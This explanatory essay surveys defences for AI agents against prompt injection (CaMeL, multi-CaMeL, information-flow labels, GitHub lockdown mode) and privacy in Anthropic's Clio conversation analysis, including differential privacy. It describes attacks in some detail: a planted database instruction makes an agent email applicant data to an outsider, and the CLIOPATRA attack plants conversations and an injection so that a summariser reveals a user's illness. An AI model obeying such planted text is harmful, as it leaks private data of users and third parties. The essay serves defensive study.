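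If the user in the GitHub demonstration had asked CaMeL to summarise the open issues, the program would have fetched the issues, passed them to the quarantined model to summarise and displayed the result. The program would have had no step that opened a private repository, and the planted issue couldn't have added one. CaMeL is less suited to a request such as "do whatever the issues ask", because the plan then depends on text that the privileged model isn't allowed to read.

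According to the summary in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks on AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's loss of usefulness as comparatively modest, but identifies a gap in its protection when one agent calls another.

They built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, summarised it and told a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction, which the first two agents treated as untrusted data while keeping to their plans. But the coordinating agent's request to the notification agent included the summary, and the notification agent treated the entire request as coming from its user. It therefore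 also followed the planted instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

The text had lost its label when one agent passed it to the next. In the repaired version, multi-CaMeL, agents send instructions and untrusted data separately, and the data keeps a record of where it came from. The researchers compared the designs using five models on MultiAgentDojo, an extension of AgentDojo for several agents. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The difference between the two CaMeL designs is tiny, so the constructed attack is better evidence of the flaw than the benchmark is. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, but the loss was modest for the strongest models.

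*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets its quarantined agent use tools, and the labels limit which ones remain available after the agent has read untrusted data. An agent investigating a stranger's bug report could still search the public code, which the Dual LLM pattern would forbid.

### When labels spread until little is allowed

The usual objection to information-flow control is that labels only become more restrictive. A maintainer's assistant reads both strangers' issues and private plans every day, so if it works in one long session, it soon can't post anything in public. The basic agent's drop from 93.3% to 20.0% on the Slack tasks shows how severe the restriction can be.

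Under the same checks, FIDES completed 47.6% of the Slack tasks, recovering a little over a third of that loss. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) attributes the gain to keeping untrusted data out of the planning model's context, so the checks block fewer actions. Labeling individual fields helps in the same way. GitHub generates an issue's number and date, while a stranger writes its title and text, so the agent can read the number without making its context untrusted.

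Starting a new session is simpler. The assistant can finish with the public issues, discard that context and begin the private work with a clean label. Any notes it carries over must keep their labels, or the new session would have the same flaw as the three-agent system.

Labels can also mark unsafe content as trusted. Microsoft treats files in private repositories as trusted, but developers may paste customers' messages or error reports into them, and the Sentry study showed what a planted error report can do. After an agent reads such a file, its context is labelled trusted and private, so the rule would let it publish. Treating all private content as untrusted would close this gap but also stop many legitimate tasks. An operator could instead mark particular folders as untrusted, but someone would have to keep the list up to date.

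### When people approve by habit

Most of these systems ask a person for approval when a check fails, and people get used to approving. The GitHub demonstration relied on this habit, and Meta says its own rule can fail when a user confirms a warning without reading it.

Microsoft replies that labels make questions rarer and more specific. By default, Claude Desktop asks about every tool call, and most of them are harmless. A system with labels asks only when an action would break a rule, and it can show who would gain access to the information, as in "This would show private code to everyone," which is easier to judge than "Allow this tool?"

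This is plausible, but asking users fewer questions doesn't guarantee that they'll answer carefully. If the labels are too strict, users will get repeated false alarms and learn to dismiss them. For the few actions that should never happen, such as publishing private code after reading a stranger's issue, blocking the agent is safer than asking the user. A user who wants to publish the code can still do it without the agent. Microsoft's software for developers supports both blocking and asking.

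### GitHub's current settings

Besides read-only mode, GitHub's connector has a lockdown mode, announced in December (GitHub, 2025), that restricts whose text the agent can read. In public repositories, the agent receives only content written by people with push access, meaning permission to change the code. Tools that fetch an issue or pull request return an error if its author lacks push access, and certain other tools leave out contributions from people without it. Users turn the mode on with the `X-MCP-Lockdown` header or, in the local program, the `--lockdown-mode` flag.

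Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* quotes GitHub's documentation as saying that the mode doesn't affect private repositories. It therefore doesn't filter strangers' text that someone has copied into a private repository. It also doesn't filter text from anyone with push access, including someone using a colleague's stolen account.

The connector also scans tool calls on public repositories for secrets, such as passwords and keys. GitHub (2025) introduced the scan in August and warned that it doesn't stop leaks of other information, so it would not have stopped the leak of a salary and a plan to move abroad.

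An experimental feature of the connector attaches integrity and confidentiality labels to its results. The labels have no effect unless the client enforces them. GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line assistant, enforces them when the user sets an experimental flag, but Microsoft says this enforcement so far covers only some of GitHub's tools and no other connectors.

| Setting | Effect on the 2025 demonstration | What it leaves open |
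|---|---|---|
| Read-only mode | The agent can't open the pull request | Images, links and other tools |
| Lockdown mode | The agent never receives the planted issue | Text from people with push access and from private repositories |
| Secret scanning | None, because the leaked details weren't passwords or keys | Other private information |
| Labels, with Copilot CLI | The client blocks the pull request or asks the user | Tools and connectors it doesn't cover |

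Lockdown mode suits an assistant that works on private code and occasionally consults a public project. It doesn't help a maintainer who wants an agent to sort bug reports from strangers, because it hides those reports. GitHub mentions public dashboards that summarise all of a repository's activity, and these would be incomplete for the same reason.

That maintainer could use two sessions with different credentials. In the first, the agent reads strangers' issues with a credential that covers only the public repository and allows comments but not code changes. A planted instruction could make the agent post a foolish comment, but the agent would have no private data to include. In the second, the agent reads the private repositories with lockdown and read-only modes on, has no other connectors, and runs in an application that doesn't load outside images. When a public bug report matters to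 the private work, the maintainer can describe the bug to the second agent in their own words.

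## Conversation logs: an AI that reads everything and reports only summaries

The maintainer in the last example can keep private text from the public because they don't have to publish anything from the private session. A company that wants to publish findings about private records has a harder problem, since it must release some information from them. Anthropic has this problem with people's conversations with its assistant, Claude, which show how people use AI but also contain medical histories and business plans. In December 2024 it introduced Clio, a system in which models read the conversations and human analysts see only descriptions of large groups of them.

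### From a conversation to a cluster

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how a small model, Claude 3 Haiku, reads a user's conversation with Claude and answers a set question about it, such as what the user wanted. The model is instructed to leave out names, places and other identifying details. If a user gives a name and address and asks for help with a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler, the model might write that the user asked for help with a complaint to a landlord. Anthropic calls each answer a facet. An ordinary program can work out some facets, such as the number of messages.

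Another program turns the written answer into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that lies close to the lists for sentences with similar meanings. The k-means algorithm then sorts the embeddings into clusters, placing the boiler letter with other complaints about housing.

Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. For each remaining cluster, a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads 50 of the short answers, along with 50 similar ones from outside the cluster for contrast. It then writes a title and a two-sentence description, again with instructions to omit private details. The same model, prompted as an auditor, rates the description from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes clusters that reveal private information. Claude then arranges the clusters in a hierarchy for analysts to browse. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run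 on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81.

### Accuracy and privacy tests

To measure accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Its accuracy was 84% on a similar set about harmful subjects. The researchers attribute part of the drop to the model's evasiveness about such subjects, which probably also lowered the quality of the test conversations. People who checked 200 real conversations judged 96% of the short answers accurate. In a separate check, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there.

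The auditor rated the text for privacy at three stages. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, which counts as private. After the first model summarised them, the share fell to about 1.5%, and no final cluster description scored 3 or below. The paper gives this sample's size as 5,000 conversations in its text but 25,000 in its list of runs.

These results depend on the auditor, which is also Clio's last filter, so a kind of leak it can't recognise would pass the filter and go uncounted. The auditor classified 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly, but the researchers had made the private examples by adding invented details, such as names and addresses, to harmless descriptions. The auditor's instructions give the best score to a description of a user's severe suicidal thoughts because it names nobody. That makes sense when the description covers hundreds of people, but not when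 it fits only one.

### Research runs and safety runs

Anthropic used Clio to study a million conversations from October 2024. Web and mobile app development was the largest category, at over 10%, and thousands of small clusters covered subjects such as dream interpretation and crossword hints.

Anthropic also uses Clio to help enforce its rules. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes a network of automated accounts that used Claude to write spam for search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they formed a conspicuous cluster. Anthropic also ran Clio before the 2024 US elections. It has also used Clio to find mistakes in its existing safety classifiers, which had wrongly flagged job seekers' requests for help with their own résumés.

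These safety runs leave out the minimum cluster sizes and the auditor, and authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Staff need to identify a spammer's account before they can ban it. The claim that people see only summaries of large groups therefore applies only to research runs. In a safety run, users' privacy depends on Anthropic's controls over which employees can see the results.

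### Outside researchers

Anthropic began to open the system to a few outsiders in February 2026 and renamed it Anthropic Insights in August. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The researchers wrote questions for Claude to answer about each conversation, and they received cluster descriptions and totals. Before they did, Anthropic's staff read every cluster description and edited or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study. Anthropic later published what the researchers had received.

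Nobody in the research groups could compare a cluster with the conversations behind it, so a badly worded question was hard to detect. The groups tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with AI, where they could check the answers. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading categories in the real study.

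Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) adds that Claude will find a fault in every conversation if the question requires one. It also warns that the 2024 accuracy figures cover only conversation topics, so they don't support clusters about users' emotions or Claude's behaviour. This second warning matters for results that rest on that kind of judgement, such as Stanford's finding that over half of the conversations delegated consequential work to Claude.

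### How two totals reveal one person's secret

A total can reveal a secret even if it is accurate and names nobody. Suppose a company lets managers question an agent about a health survey. A manager asks how many people in a department have a certain condition, and the agent answers seven. The manager then asks for the number excluding anyone who joined in March, and the answer is six. If Maya is the only person who joined in March, the manager now knows that she has the condition:

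7 − 6 = 1

This is a differencing attack. A rule that hides groups smaller than five wouldn't stop it, since both totals are larger. A `SELECT`-only role wouldn't stop it either, because answering both questions only requires reading data.

Anthropic describes a related problem in its own data. If 70% of the conversations in a cluster of 100 have low frustration and 29% have medium, the remaining conversation must be in the suppressed "high" category. Anthropic treats this inference as a privacy harm only if it exposes something about an identifiable person or group. This is defensible, because the subtraction doesn't show who was frustrated, and the manager could name Maya only by knowing when she joined.

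### Reconstructing a whole dataset

Small errors in the answers don't prevent such attacks if there are enough answers. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved this in *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy* (2003). In their setting, a dataset covers n people, and each person i has a secret value dᵢ, which is 1 if the person has the condition and 0 otherwise. The attacker chooses a group of people, q, and asks how many have it. The system's answer, A(q), may be wrong by up to E:

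|A(q) − Σ dᵢ| ≤ E, where the sum covers everyone in q

If the attacker asks about every possible group and then finds any list of guesses that fits all the answers to within E, that list is wrong about at most 4E people. Among the people the list wrongly marks as having the condition, the true count is zero, so the system's answer for that group is at most E. The list's count for the group is the group's size, which must be within E of that answer, so the group has at most 2E members. The same argument limits the people wrongly marked as healthy to 2E. With 1,000 people and errors of up to 10, the attacker is right about at least 960.

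Asking about every group would take 2ⁿ questions, which is impossible for all but tiny datasets, so Dinur and Nissim also proved a practical version. If E grows more slowly than √n (E = o(√n)), an attacker can efficiently compute almost everyone's value by asking about roughly n(log n)² randomly chosen groups. For 10,000 people, √n is 100, but the theorem describes what happens as n grows and doesn't set an exact threshold for any one dataset.

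The result applies only to an attacker who knows who is in the dataset, can choose the groups freely and can run many queries. A statistics tool that accepts an agent's own queries may meet all of these conditions. Anthropic Insights doesn't meet them all, because researchers can't select named people and each study draws a new random sample.

### A limit on one person's influence

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn from an answer because of one person's record. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Nissim and Adam Smith introduced the idea in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006). Let M be a method of answering that includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one person's record. In its now common form, the definition calls M (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

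Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε gives more privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for cases where the main limit fails. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, changing Maya's record can make any result at most e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely. A manager who knew everyone else's records and was 50% sure that Maya had the condition could become at most 62% sure after seeing the result.

For a count, the system can achieve this by adding random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, whose probability density at x is (ε/2)·e^(−ε|x|). One person's record changes the true count by at most 1, so it shifts the distribution of answers by at most 1 and changes the density at any answer by a factor of at most e^ε.

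With ε = 0.5, the scale is 2 and the standard deviation, a measure of the typical error, is √2 × 2, or about 2.8. The manager might receive 9.3 for the whole department and 4.9 without Maya, or 5.6 and 8.1. The difference between the two answers has a standard deviation of √(2.8² + 2.8²), or about 4, so the manager can learn little from it about whether the true difference is 1 or 0.

The tradeoff is lower accuracy for small groups. An error of 2.8 makes a count of seven nearly useless but hardly matters for a count of 7,000.

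### Why questions need a budget

The manager could ask the same question repeatedly. If the system adds fresh noise each time, the errors tend to cancel, and the average of k answers has a standard deviation √k times smaller. After 400 answers, the standard deviation is 2.8/20, or about 0.14. If the manager also averages 400 answers to the question without Maya, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of about 0.2, so the manager can easily tell whether the true difference is 1 or 0.

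Differential privacy accounts for this because the values of ε add up. Four hundred answers at ε = 0.5 have a combined ε of 200, and e^200 is too large to protect anyone. The system therefore needs a budget, a total ε that it won't exceed. With a budget of 1, it can give two answers at ε = 0.5 and must then refuse further questions. It could instead give 400 answers at ε = 0.0025, but each would have a standard deviation of about 566. Repeating the question no longer helps, because the average of those 400 answers would have a standard deviation of 28, compared with 1.4 for a single answer that used the whole budget.

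Storing the first noisy answer and returning it again would save budget, but the manager can get a new one by rewording the question or asking how many people don't have the condition. Two managers can also combine their answers, so the budget has to apply to the dataset as a whole and not to each user. An agent can send hundreds of queries during one task. The program that answers them must therefore track the budget, because a model told to conserve it might not do so.

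### Cliopatra

Clio adds no noise. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested whether an outsider could make Clio reveal one user's illness. They attacked a copy on their own computers, not Anthropic's service. They wrote 100 artificial medical conversations, each mentioning a user's age, gender, symptoms and disease, and mixed them with 1,000 real conversations from WildChat.

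The attacker knows the target's age, gender and one symptom, as a friend might, and has a list of possible diseases. The attacker also knows which models Clio uses and its minimum cluster size, and can open accounts, talk to the assistant and read the published summaries.

The attack works because each of Clio's protections can fail. Claude 3 Haiku left the disease in 49 of the 100 short answers, despite its instructions. Clio groups conversations by similarity, so an outsider can write conversations that resemble the target's, and these can end up in the same cluster. The planted conversations count towards the minimum cluster size, so a cluster can pass with only one real user in it. The model that writes the cluster's description also reads the planted text, which contains a prompt injection designed to make it include the disease.

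The table shows the results for four families of models. When the summaries didn't help, the attacker could guess the disease from the known details or give no answer. Guessing alone was right 22% of the time.

| Models in the copy of Clio | Correct, with guesses allowed | Answered without guessing | Share of those answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71% | 65% | 98.4% |
| Gemma | 37% | 19% | 100% |
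| Llama | 37% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 34% | 17% | 100% |

The paper's headline figure of 65% comes from Qwen, a model that Clio's prompts weren't designed for. With Claude's models, the attacker got an answer for 17 of the 100 targets, but all 17 were correct. Using a model to interpret the summaries, and guessing when necessary, raised the attacker's success rate with Claude from 34% to 39%.

Larger datasets made the attack harder, because the target's conversation was less likely to be grouped with the planted ones. For an attacker who knew five symptoms, the share of targets whose disease was revealed with Claude models fell from 26% among 1,000 conversations to 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The answers were still all correct. Anthropic's studies use even larger datasets, so the average user's risk from this attack is probably very small.

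Clio's auditor flagged none of the 163 cluster descriptions from which the researchers had extracted a disease. It gave more than half of them the top score, because they contained no names or places and it treated age, gender and illness as general information. This is the weakness in the original privacy test. A version of the attack designed to escape notice disguised the disease as part of an ordinary essay request, and at most 15% of those summaries still contained the target's age, gender or symptoms.

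The attack also recovered secret keys from 56 of 100 coding conversations. That test favoured the attacker because each conversation included a request for the key to appear unchanged.

### Anthropic's reply

Annamalai and colleagues told Anthropic about the attack before publishing it. By their account, Anthropic acknowledged the general risk, questioned how feasible the attack was, and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access to Clio.

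In its August appendix, Anthropic says that planting conversations is possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward. Anthropic publishes a study's dates only afterwards, so an outsider wouldn't know when to plant them or what the researchers would ask. The planted conversations would also have to survive random sampling, form a tight cluster and get past both the auditor and a human reviewer.

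Annamalai and colleagues answer that outside researchers, and people they know, can learn a study's design in advance. Anthropic considers an outsider who plants conversations and a researcher who designs a malicious study, but not a researcher who does both. Annamalai and colleagues also argue that criminals already send AI services enormous numbers of automated messages.

Anthropic's best argument is that its studies use only a sample of conversations. If a study used one in a thousand, it would leave out the target's conversation 99.9% of the time, so an attacker after one particular person would nearly always fail, however many conversations they planted. An attacker with details of thousands of patients might still expose a few, and a partner who knew the study's design could prepare for it.

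Anthropic also commissioned a privacy audit from Imperial College London. It gave the auditors the finished clusters, two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits. The auditors couldn't identify any user, though they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project from its distinctive wording. The audit is useful evidence about the data Anthropic released, but it doesn't address Cliopatra, because the auditors couldn't plant conversations before the study.

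Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially. Larger minimums would hide more tools and rare topics and force an attacker to open more accounts, but they can't guarantee that the accounts in a cluster belong to different people.

Other companies have built similar systems. Annamalai and colleagues expect them to have the same weaknesses but haven't attacked them. OpenAI's system sorts conversations into fixed categories and publishes results only for groups of at least 100 users. The output contains no free text, so a planted instruction can't make the system write a user's disease into it. An attacker could still fill a category with planted conversations, then subtract them from the published results to work out the remaining ones.

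### Urania

*Urania* (2025) presents a version of Clio with differential privacy. *SHIP* (2026) tests Urania against other private methods and outlines its steps. A model extracts a short summary and keywords from each conversation. After a private clustering step, the system counts the keywords in each cluster, adds noise to the counts and selects the most frequent keywords. It also adds noise to each cluster's size.

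A model writes the final description from the selected keywords alone, so it never reads a planted conversation. Anything computed from a differentially private result, without going back to the data, keeps the same guarantee. No description the model writes can therefore reveal more about the conversations than the keywords already do.

Adding noise to the counts isn't enough to protect users if the keywords come from their conversations. A rare disease mentioned by one user would reveal something about that user just by appearing in the output. A private system has to use a list of keywords fixed beforehand, or publish a keyword only when its noisy count passes a threshold. Either way, it loses rare subjects, including new ones that an analyst might most want to discover.

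Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on Urania with ε set to 25 and 50. With Claude's models, the attacker's accuracy fell from 100% against Clio to 48% at ε = 25 and 65% at ε = 50. With Qwen, it fell to 51% at ε = 25 but was back at 100% at ε = 50. The researchers chose these very weak settings for comparison with Clio's auditor. At ε = 25, the formal limit is a factor of about 72 billion, so the lower success rate, like the tests of Clio's layers, shows only how one attack performed, and a different attack might do better.

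According to Annamalai and colleagues, Urania's creators found that it became substantially less useful even at weak privacy settings, and that it covered topics less well. Google uses Urania to study what people ask of Nano Banana, its image generator and editor. Its report, *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026), is more favourable, and says evaluators preferred Urania's summaries to ones made without privacy protection. Both findings can be true, because a description built from common keywords may read well but omit less common topics. Google has an interest in the method's reputation, and Kairouz, who co-wrote the Cliopatra paper, works there.

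Private methods also tend to lose connections between facts. *SHIP* notes that most report each attribute separately. An analyst could learn roughly how many conversations concern taxes and how many are in Spanish, but not how many Spanish conversations concern taxes.

### Layers or a mathematical limit

Tamkin and colleagues explain that Anthropic chose layers because a formal guarantee is difficult to apply to the rich written descriptions that Clio exists to produce. Analysts using Clio found spam networks and crossword hints without listing either in advance, and a keyword count with added noise might have missed both. Each layer also reduces accidental leaks, as the fall from 10% to 1.5% indicates. Even a specialist could find this adequate. In *Research highlight*, a blog post about the attack, Ted recalls thinking that Clio sounded relatively reasonable and that differential privacy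 might have been overkill.

Layers protect best when they fail independently. If each of four layers missed one leak in ten at random, only one in 10,000 would pass all four. An attacker who designs a conversation to defeat all four at once removes that advantage. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that failures might be correlated, but their test used ordinary conversations, in which nobody was trying to make the layers fail together.

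Differential privacy limits how much a release can leak about a conversation, whatever method the attacker uses and whatever they already know, even if they planted every other conversation in the dataset. It also lets an organisation add up the risk from successive releases, which no auditor's score allows.

The strength of the limit depends on its settings. Urania protects each conversation separately, so a person who discusses the same illness in 20 conversations, each protected at ε = 1, has a combined ε of up to 20. Protecting each user would require more noise or a cap on how many conversations one user contributes. The definition also covers only the published output. The models still read every conversation, and employees with access to the raw data can still misuse it.

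Layers are a sensible choice when only a few trusted analysts see the descriptions, since they would risk their jobs by planting conversations and the company can withdraw their access. Once data is published, however, anyone can copy it and later apply attacks that nobody has invented yet. For publication, a company could agree on a list of topics beforehand, count each user once and add noise to the counts under a fixed privacy budget. Readers would lose the descriptions and the rarest topics. The company in the survey example needs only counts, so it could adopt this design at once, but its managers would have to accept imprecise answers for a department of a few dozen people.
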